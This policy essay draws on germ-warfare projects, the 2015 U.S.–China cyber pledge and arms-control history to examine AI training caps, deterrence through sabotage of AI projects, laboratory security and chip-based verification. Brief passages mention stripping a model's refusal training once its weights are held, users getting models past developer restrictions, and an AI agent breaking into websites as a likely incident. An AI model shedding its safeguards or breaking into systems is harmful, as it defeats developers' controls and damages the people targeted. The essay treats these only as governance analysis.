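*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, September 2001) revealed three secret American projects. The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to study a small Soviet bomb designed to release germs as a fine mist. After failing to find or buy one, it built a replica without a fuse and tested how well it spread harmless substances. In Project Bacchus, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment to show how easily terrorists could do the same. This project also used only harmless substances.

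Project Jefferson included a plan to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Russian scientists had announced in 1995 that they had added genes from another microbe to anthrax, and they reported in a 1997 paper that the modified strain defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. They called the work peaceful. The Americans asked for a sample to test against their own vaccine. Russia repeatedly promised one but never sent it, so the Pentagon planned to create the strain itself. Here one country's ambiguous research did lead another to do something similar, and both described their work as harmless.

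American officials disagreed about whether Clear Vision was legal. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the treaty permitted the project because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb. Some officials admitted that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out all three projects at once.

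Most defensive work doesn't raise this problem. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes detectors, protective equipment and training for emergency workers as clearly benign. It describes "threat assessment", which means studying what an enemy's weapon could do, as much less convincing as defence. To find out whether a vaccine works against a new germ, scientists may have to make the germ. Alibekov calls this kind of research a "dark zone". His example is genetic work on the virus used in smallpox vaccine. That virus is so closely related to the smallpox virus that the results would apply to both.

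The projects, which government lawyers considered legal, also damaged the treaty without any response from a rival. In 2001 the Bush administration left the treaty unverified by rejecting a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason was to keep such projects secret. They also feared that inspections would show enemies where the United States was most vulnerable.

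James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret work "foolish, but not illegal". He thought the government should do such research openly, because others would ignore the lawyers' distinctions and assume the worst if they discovered a secret project. But openness has risks too. According to FAS, one Soviet germ bomb closely resembled an American design that the United States had declassified in the 1970s.

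### Russian accusations

American spending on biodefence grew after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Russian officials and media accused the United States of running an offensive programme in laboratories around the world, especially in former Soviet states such as Georgia, and of using germs from those laboratories to attack Russia. CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) lists these accusations and judges them false.

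The timing suggests that the new spending didn't cause the accusations, because CISSM's list begins in 1998, three years before the attacks and the disclosure of the secret projects. Moscow had also made such claims on and off since 1949, most famously during the Korean War, when it falsely accused the United States of using germ weapons. The accusations continued both while the United States had an offensive programme and after it gave the programme up, so they are weak evidence of how Moscow interpreted American behaviour. CISSM also finds that Russian intelligence agencies evidently set up many of the media outlets involved to spread such claims, which suggests propaganda.

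Propaganda can still create real fear. The Soviet scientists briefed by the KGB had no way to check what they were told, and many believed it. In 2012 Vladimir Putin wrote that future weapons would include "genetic" ones, and his defence minister promised to develop the kinds of weapons he had listed. According to Zilinskas, some Russian commentators supported this, arguing that the United States was already doing it. An accusation that began as a lie may therefore encourage a buildup years later among people who believe it. The secret American projects probably made the lie easier to believe.

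### What Obama and Xi promised

The 2015 pledge was much narrower than the biological weapons treaty. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) records that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It didn't cover spying on governments, stealing military secrets or building cyber forces.

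The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, but Obama had other ways to put pressure on China. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying in May 2014, and news reports shortly before the summit said his administration was preparing sanctions. Nine days before the pledge, Obama described the alleged theft of trade secrets as "an act of aggression", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

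### A decline that began a year early

In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye looked for evidence that the pledge had worked by reviewing the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it counted 262 successful intrusions, 182 against organisations in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. Activity began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms and campaign against corruption, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, and saw the pledge as only one point in a longer change.

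The pledge may have contributed to the decline in intrusions. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly count fell by an average of about two a month up to July 2015 and at least 3.5 a month after that, a period that includes the pledge. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity. The threat of sanctions could also explain the faster decline.

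The latest figures may be too low, since victims can take months to discover an intrusion. FireEye's data also came mostly from its own customers and investigations. Some of the hacking may have moved elsewhere. Researchers quoted in NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* reported new spying on targets in Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

Hacking of Western companies did not stop, either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye found 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included semiconductor makers and an American aerospace company. In several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network. Even when hackers steal data, it can be hard to tell whether they have broken the pledge. Navigation technology, for example, is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer, and FireEye said it couldn't definitively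 classify such cases without knowing who used the data.

American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge. To prove this, they would have to show that the Chinese government carried out or knowingly supported a theft with the intent of helping companies compete. FireEye doubted that the government directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since some might be contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers. Neither a decline in hacking nor a new intrusion therefore proves whether a government kept its word.

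### New cyber forces after the pledge

On 31 December 2015, three months after the pledge, China placed its military cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, with the same standing as other branches of the military. This was a large and visible buildup, but the pledge did not forbid it. It shouldn't have come as a complete surprise, because China had promised in a military strategy published in May 2015 to speed up development of a cyber force.

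The same reorganisation may have helped China keep the pledge. FireEye expected it to bring scattered hacking units under closer control and to stop officers from using state resources for unauthorised or criminal work. A government needs that control to make its hackers comply with an agreement. The force could therefore have made China more likely to keep its pledge on commercial theft, even as it made China more dangerous in a war.

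In September 2018 the Pentagon published a new cyber strategy that called for American forces to "defend forward", by disrupting or stopping malicious cyber activity at its source, and to contest adversaries continuously. Chin notes in *The Collateral Frictions of “Defending Forward”* that this would make offensive operations normal practice. The strategy described these operations as defence, though they may take place inside another country's networks.

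Within weeks, Lyu Jinghua, a former colonel in the Chinese military, responded to the change in *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*. The American law professor Robert Chesney replied in *An American Perspective on a Chinese Perspective* (2018) that she had asked fair questions but had treated the policy as unprovoked, which he found deeply unconvincing. In her answer, *What Really Matters in 'Defending Forward'?*, Lyu pointed out that her American critics agreed with her about the risk of escalation. The two sides still disagreed about who had caused that risk, as the spiral model would predict.

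One analyst's article doesn't show what the Chinese government thought, and the order of events doesn't show that either buildup caused the other. The American strategy was the third in a series that began in 2011, and responded to hostile activity in general, not to one Chinese reorganisation. But Jun (2022), in *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy*, worried that the strategy might give other cyber powers no reason to avoid accidents and reckless behaviour. She argued that states wouldn't arrive at common rules just by watching each other operate, and also needed active diplomacy.

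Neither buildup broke the pledge, because the pledge did not cover military cyber forces. Governments might not have been able to agree on a wider one. Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?* quotes a retired Chinese general who, in December 2015, compared writing rules for cyberspace to great powers playing chess over their interests. Governments that see rule-writing this way are likely to accept limits only on things they can do without.

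### What carries over to AI

A cap on AI training would differ from both agreements in what inspectors have to prove.

| | Biological weapons treaty | 2015 cyber pledge | Cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Germ weapons, and germs kept without a peaceful purpose | State-backed hacking to help companies compete | Training runs above a set size |
| What stays legal | Vaccines and other defences | Spying for security reasons, and military cyber forces | Smaller runs, cyber forces and protective security |
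| What an accuser must show | The purpose of the work | The state's role and its commercial intent | The amount of computing used |
| Means of checking | No formal system | Talks, a hotline and reports by private companies | Whatever inspection the parties agree |

A limit on computing has the advantage of applying whatever a project's purpose. But purpose would matter again if the agreement made exceptions for defence. A government might want to train a forbidden model to learn how to defend against one, just as the CIA built a germ bomb in Project Clear Vision to learn what it could do. If the parties want to allow such work, they would be wise to require advance notice and outside observers. Otherwise each could run a similar project in secret and be alarmed to discover the other's.

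The Soviet case also suggests that governments should consider the motives of anyone who tells them a rival is cheating. An AI developer or a cyber command that wants money has good reason to repeat Ovchinnikov's argument and say that the other side is secretly ahead, and the secrecy around AI work would make the claim hard to disprove. A government could ask for an assessment from people whose budgets don't depend on the answer.

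Large AI projects should be easier to find than germ laboratories. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme inside an ordinary civilian industry, whereas a very large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Once training is finished, a model is more like germs or stolen files, because it is easy to copy and move. An agreement that depends on counting chips would do little to control what happens to a model after training.

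The West's calm response to the Soviet breach is the part of this history least likely to be repeated. The West had no firm evidence of the breach for 14 years after the treaty came into force. This was not disastrous, because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't think it needed germ weapons. Governments that expect advanced AI to decide who holds power would be much less willing to wait for proof, and might respond to a suspicious laboratory long before they knew what was inside it.

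## Whether guarding AI laboratories and data centres looks like preparing to cheat

An AI laboratory that wants to stop thieves has to control who enters the building, who can copy its files and who can see what its chips are doing. An agreement may depend on these controls working well, because inspectors who count chips wouldn't notice a stolen copy of a model. But the same controls hide the laboratory's work from a rival government and make it harder to sabotage, and the rival may care about both.

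### Peace through the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put sabotage at the centre of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the great powers may soon be in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked.

Rivals couldn't rely on a state's promise never to use superintelligence against them, so they would watch for any project that seemed close to building it and disable that project first. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from starting one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation, so the threat can work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage.

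According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the attacks could start with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The precedents it gives include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The threat can keep the peace only if each side can see the other's projects and damage them.

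Better security can take away both abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore favour understandings against fortifying AI projects, which they compare to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences. They do want laboratories to vet staff and secure model weights, but mainly to prevent theft by actors other than superpowers, such as criminal gangs. A great power would still find it easy to disable a laboratory that followed this advice.

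According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the situation would become dangerously unstable if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a forbidden project would do a rival 50 units of harm if it succeeded. A cyberattack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, but it does the rival 2 units of harm by damaging relations. A missile strike has a 90 percent chance, but it does the rival 20 units of harm. The cyberattack is worth making if the rival thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the project is forbidden, and it is always better than a missile strike.

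Now suppose new security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 10 percent. The rival then gains from a cyberattack only if its suspicion exceeds 40 percent, and above 45 percent it does better with missiles. If its suspicion was 30 percent and stays there, the new security ends the attacks. But if the security itself raises suspicion to 50 percent, the rival launches missiles at a project it would otherwise have hacked.

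The example also shows the danger of leaving a laboratory exposed. When sabotage is cheap and easy, a rival will attack even if it sees only a 6 percent chance that the other side is cheating, so most of its victims will be honest. Parties to an agreement would find that hard to tolerate for long.

### What hardening reveals about intentions

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardens its AI project and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation even after smaller acts of sabotage meant as warnings, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

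Hardening alone would be weak evidence that a state plans to cheat, because states that intend to comply also fear theft. Suppose an expansionist state would harden its laboratories with a probability of 0.9 and a security-seeking one with a probability of 0.8. An observer who initially put the chance that a rival is expansionist at 30 percent would then raise it only to 33 percent after seeing the new security.

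Refusing inspection is more informative. In the earlier example, a security-seeking state had a 0.5 probability of admitting inspectors, and an expansionist state had a 0.1 probability. So a state that hardens and refuses inspectors is 46 percent likely to be expansionist, compared with 9 percent for one that hardens and admits them. Even refusal is not ample confirmation, because half of security-seeking states also refuse and may do so for fear that the inspectors will spy on them.

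If a safer method of inspection meant that only one in ten security-seeking states refused, a refusal would raise the estimate to 81 percent. So better ways to inspect a guarded laboratory would help even when a state refused them, because honest states would have less reason to refuse.

### Objections to relying on sabotage

Critics of MAIM doubt that governments could see each other's projects clearly enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a push towards superintelligence and sabotages it. Governments could also miss a real push, because a new algorithm can matter more than a new data centre. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong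 model that had cost far less to develop than its American counterparts.

Arnold also thinks that the threat of sabotage would lead states to step up secrecy and counter-espionage, and that they might spread false information to make their AI look weaker than it was. The spying that MAIM requires would be hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to win the race. So a state might tighten its security because its rival was monitoring it, and the rival, now able to see less, would become more suspicious.

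Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as an alternative to an unrestrained race, but it is weaker for states that already have an agreement. Those states could inspect each other without threatening sabotage, and the threat would give them a new reason for secrecy.

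Another objection is that sabotage isn't much of a punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting the project would use up resources that could have gone into research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI, could push the state towards safer ones. But a state resisting MAIM would then build up the kind of security that alarms its rivals.

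In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a short lead into a long one. James Fearon gives a different reason for doubt. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. If he is right, a government could let its rival guard a data centre without risking its own survival.

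In another chapter, Karl Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. He advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the military power AI could bring. This advice is hard for the American government to follow, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

Some researchers think AI projects should be harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

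Both sides draw comparisons with the Cold War. A guarded data centre resembles a hardened missile silo if the work inside is permitted, and a missile defence if the owner is training a model there that would let the owner dominate others. Under an agreement, inspectors can determine which comparison is right, so whether they can check the work inside matters more than how heavily the site is guarded.

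### Vetting, encryption and bunkers

Mueller warns that a state can't maximise both protection to deter attacks and vulnerability to reassure rivals at once. But he observes that most measures to protect AI add little offensive power, and that many forms of resilience threaten nobody. How alarming a measure is depends on how much it hinders each of theft, inspection and sabotage.

| Measure | What a thief loses | What an inspector loses | What a saboteur loses |
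|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Recruits inside the laboratory | Little, if staff can still talk freely | Recruits inside the laboratory |
| Encrypting model weights | The use of stolen files | A direct look at the model | The chance to alter the model unnoticed |
| Moving a data centre underground | Very little | Much of what satellites can see | Most chances to destroy it from the air |

Vetting means checking employees for debts, foreign ties and other signs that someone could bribe or pressure them. It works about equally well against thieves and saboteurs, since both need insiders. Inspectors can still count chips, but vetting could make employees afraid to tell them about a violation. An agreement could deal with this by letting inspectors interview staff in private and protecting those who report violations.

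Strict vetting could look different in the United States and China. Arnold describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax, and notes that Chinese authorities face far fewer restrictions on counter-intelligence at home. American laboratories that began strict vetting might only be catching up, but Beijing would see a sudden increase. China's existing controls would attract no new attention.

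Encrypting a model's weights scrambles them so that a stolen file is useless without the key. Encryption offers less protection while the model is running, because ordinary chips have to unscramble the weights to use them. If the system also checks for changes, a saboteur can't alter the stored model unnoticed, but could still delete the files or wreck the chips.

How much encrypted weights hinder inspectors depends on what the agreement limits. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors need to know how much computing took place, and encrypting the weights doesn't hide that. If the agreement limits what models can do, inspectors have to test the models themselves. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, so a state might have to prove that it hadn't changed a model since the test. The laboratory could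 give inspectors a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does. Inspectors could then test the model on the laboratory's own machines and later check that the fingerprint still matched, without holding a copy of the weights.

Moving a data centre underground does the least against theft, since a thief can still reach a model through the network or an employee. It mainly protects the chips from attack. The owner may have an innocent reason to want that protection. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might strike the other's AI industry to weaken it. But a bunker also hides the data centre from satellites, and a government that claims to be guarding only against theft would struggle to explain the expense.

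A bunker also takes time to build, and the period before it is finished is dangerous. In the sabotage example, if the finished bunker would cut a missile strike's chance of success from 90 to 30 percent, a strike would no longer be worthwhile even if the rival were certain that the other side was cheating. A rival whose suspicion had reached 50 percent would therefore have to attack during construction or give up the option for good. Hendrycks and Khoja think large data centres produce too much heat to be put underground easily, so this problem may be rare.

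### How a leading state could reassure others

Inspectors can report what a laboratory is doing now, but a rival may worry more about what the government will do once it has much better AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival, a strategy they call restraint.

Powerful AI could make a government's promise less believable by raising what it would gain from breaking it. If a government would lose 10 units by breaking its word and could gain only 5 by exploiting its lead, its promise is believable. If better AI later raises the gain to 50, the same penalty no longer restrains the government, even if its leaders' values haven't changed.

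Expensive gestures have the same problem. Patell and Guest argue that a cost the government pays whatever it does later doesn't show whether the state is restrained or aggressive. Both kinds of state want to avoid an attack while they are building powerful AI, and the aggressive one has more to gain from getting through that period safely. By this reasoning, spending heavily on laboratory security would not prove good intentions. Refundable costs are more promising, because the state gets its money back only if it shows restraint.

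One such sacrifice would be to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States turned on its rivals. Unlike a bunker, this arrangement would deliberately leave the owner exposed. The host would also be tempted to steal the models, so the owner would want strong encryption, which would still allow the host to switch off the chips.

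A deposit small enough for Congress to accept might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. An aggressive government might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept their more drastic ideas today.

They also consider making it impossible for American AI to help with an attack. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. But users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent. Foreign governments would also need proof that every known system obeyed the rule and that no secret system existed. The secrecy that protects models from theft makes both claims harder to verify.

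Some steps meant to reassure rivals could alarm them. Patell and Guest suggest tighter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes derived from AI, but acknowledge that announcing this could make rivals think new weapons were coming. They are more hopeful when a rival is unsure whether AI could bring dominance or whether the United States would abuse it, because a moderately convincing set of measures might then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

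### Inspecting chips without exposing the laboratory

A chip that recorded its own use could let a laboratory prove that it was obeying a cap without opening itself to outsiders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor attached to an AI chip, which would provide verifiable information about what the chip had done and could restrict what it did next. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it.

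Both sides would have to trust the design. The US National Security Agency may have planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and a state could suspect the same of any security device its rival supplied. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the device together, or that each chip could carry one processor from each side and shut down if the processors gave different results. Each side could also build the enclosures that seal the other side's chips, which would give each a reason to make enclosures the other can't open.

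Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing perhaps one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If the test always detects tampering, a cheat who slipped 100 altered devices into production would have a less than 10 percent chance of being caught. The chance would rise to 63 percent with 1,000 devices and 95 percent with 3,000.

These odds are better suited to enforcing a cap on training than to preventing theft. A forbidden training run needs thousands of chips, so a cheat would probably get caught, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might be able to extract a model by compromising a single device. A laboratory would therefore still need guards, vetting and encryption even if every chip reported accurately. The technology isn't ready either, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

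Better instruments can also reveal too much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off between transparency and security to an imagined agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Harmless-looking reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. AI would make these inferences easier, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools.

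Daley fears a feedback loop. A state that worries about what its rival can infer shares less data. The rival becomes less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state worry more. Politicians who dislike the agreement can speed this up by treating every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification has failed. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that no instrument could have settled the difference.

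If Daley is right, a laboratory might tighten its secrecy because the other side has become better at analysing data. The other side could easily mistake the added secrecy for preparation to cheat, especially if it didn't realise how much its own new tools could reveal.

His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the inspected side should be able to check that a monitoring system collects and passes on only what the agreement requires. For instance, a laboratory that sends hourly figures on chip use shows its rival when each experiment started and how long it lasted. A sealed device could instead report only whether any run had crossed the limit, and do so immediately. Speed matters because, as Daley notes, a report that arrives after a model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning. He admits that nobody knows whether such filtering would hold up against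 a determined state. Researchers have demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this is far from a working treaty.

Of the measures considered here, encryption is the easiest to combine with inspection under a training cap, because it hides the model but leaves the computing visible. Vetting staff is nearly as good if they can speak to inspectors. Sealed chips could eventually serve both security and inspection. A bunker is the hardest to make acceptable, and its owner would be wise to admit inspectors before construction starts, because a rival would be most afraid while it could still strike.

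Even full inspection would not satisfy a rival that wanted to keep the power to destroy a project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states won't accept a halt to AI development unless they can block violations as well as detect them. But if inspectors gave enough warning, a party could respond to a violation in other ways, such as suspending trade or restarting its own training.

### When the parties are laboratories

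Companies own most of the AI laboratories, data centres and models, so they would have to carry out much of any agreement between governments. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers have different secrets and incentives. In their chapter of the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest including companies in an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and firms that would set common standards for military AI. These standards would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by requiring different hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

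Laboratories have also begun to make their own commitments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his company committed to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic had announced before these commitments that it was moving engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so that move was not a reaction to them.

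An AI company could secure its laboratory against theft while letting an embedded outside evaluator monitor the work, much as a resident inspector does in a state. This would reassure competitors only if they trusted the evaluator and could learn whether the evaluator had found a violation.

A company has less reason than a government to see a competitor's security as hostile. Every laboratory has trade secrets to protect, so new security measures reveal almost nothing about its plans. Companies also can't lawfully sabotage each other, so hardening one company's systems doesn't deprive the others of a legitimate means of enforcement. Mueller does, however, mention that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security. If security slows a laboratory down, its competitors may welcome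 the spending.

Secrecy could still undermine an agreement between laboratories to slow down together. If one of them closed off a research group and barred the evaluators from it, the others might suspect a hidden training run and speed up their own work. To show that secrecy was the cause, an investigator would need internal messages or decisions linking the faster work to it.

A foreign government that treats American companies as arms of the state may be harder to reassure than a competing company. Patell and Guest note that the US military has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Evaluators who satisfied the American companies might not satisfy Beijing, which would want to help choose the inspectors or design the devices.

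## The United States and China since September 2026

Between September and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of incidents and, according to the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to inspect each other's AI laboratories. In the same months, the Trump administration was pressing Congress for an unprecedented rise in defence spending. This is the closest real case to a buildup after an AI agreement, but it is imperfect because the administration had asked for the money before the two governments agreed on anything.

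### What the two governments agreed

When Xi Jinping's talks in Washington ended on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) includes both texts. They differ mainly in that the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

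Neither text limits spending or capability. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that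 shut down a hospital. Neither example involves a budget or a new military unit. A government worried about the other's military AI would do better to raise it in the dialogue, which has a broader scope.

The next exchange in that dialogue was due by November. The Korea Times interpreted that exchange as the leaders' meeting. It is unclear whether officials also held separate talks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

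The difference could matter a great deal in a war. If a general approves an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the drones comply with the narrower rule because a human was involved in starting the operation, even though no human was involved in the decisions to fire. Trump has not made clear which rule he meant. He told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions, according to *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (張, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding.

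China's published account is even vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The passage doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had said something very similar at the White House in September, so the Chinese account of Shenzhen contains no new commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Xinhua's wording next to Bessent's, and its headline follows Bessent's.

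Bessent may be right about what Xi said in private, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. The danger is that American officials could later accuse Xi of breaking his word if China's army fielded a weapon they considered too autonomous, and Chinese officials could truthfully reply that they had never announced such a promise. The earlier calculation about vague agreements applies here.

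Neither government could easily check the other's compliance either. Satellites can't show whether an officer approved a strike, and an army could write the record of approval afterwards. A domestic law would give a rival somewhat more evidence, because a president who wanted to abandon the rule would have to change the law or break it, whereas he could drop an unwritten understanding without telling anyone. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the American military adopts AI, but Congress hasn't passed them.

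### The American request and the new command

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for national defence in the 2027 fiscal year, up from about $1 trillion in 2026, according to *ترامب يطالب الكونغرس بإقرار 1.5 تريليون دولار للإنفاق العسكري* from the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. The increase would exceed China's military spending in 2025, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put at about $336 billion. The administration wants the money for arms factories, readiness, munitions and missile defence, including the shield it calls the Golden Dome.

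Chinese officials had five months to study this request before they agreed to the September dialogue. They can't have expected the dialogue to stop it, and the request can't have been an attempt to exploit the dialogue. Judging by the earlier arms control cases, such long notice should have made the request less alarming.

Missile defence may be an exception, as it was for Russia under New START. China has more reason than Russia to worry about it because China has far fewer nuclear weapons. A treaty is also unlikely to reassure either side soon. Trump told Reuters in November that he liked the idea of joint limits on nuclear weapons but thought they would be very hard to negotiate.

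By early December Congress had not passed the request, and a temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December. On 2 December Trump demanded the full amount in a social media post. He wrote that China was spending more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies, but gave no basis for the figure.

| Measure of military spending | Amount | Trump's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
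| China's declared budget for 2026 | About $280 billion (1.94 trillion yuan) | 14 |
| SIPRI's estimate for China in 2025 | $336 billion | 12 |
| US national defence budget for 2026 | About $1 trillion | 4 |

Crosscheck's *Trump Overstates China’s Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (2026) puts Trump's figure for Chinese military spending at 7 to 14 times any credible estimate. That implies credible estimates of roughly $290 billion to $570 billion, all well below what the United States already spends. If SIPRI's estimate is about right for everything except subsidies, the subsidies would have to be worth eleven times that amount for Trump's figure to be correct. In the same post, Trump wrote that no country could come close to American capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with China spending four times as much as the United States.

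The post is better evidence about American budget politics than about American fears. The administration's other reasons for wanting money had little to do with China. In June it asked for a further $87.6 billion, including $67.15 billion for the military, to pay for the war with Iran, replace depleted weapons and improve readiness. In December two Democratic senators, Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine, were preparing a deal that would increase defence spending in return for a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran. If Congress passes a larger budget on those terms, the increase won't be a response to China's actions.

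Congress may not approve the full $1.5 trillion in any case. The administration hoped to pass $350 billion of it through reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority approve budget measures without votes from the other party, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The remaining $1.15 trillion would still be about 15 percent more than in 2026.

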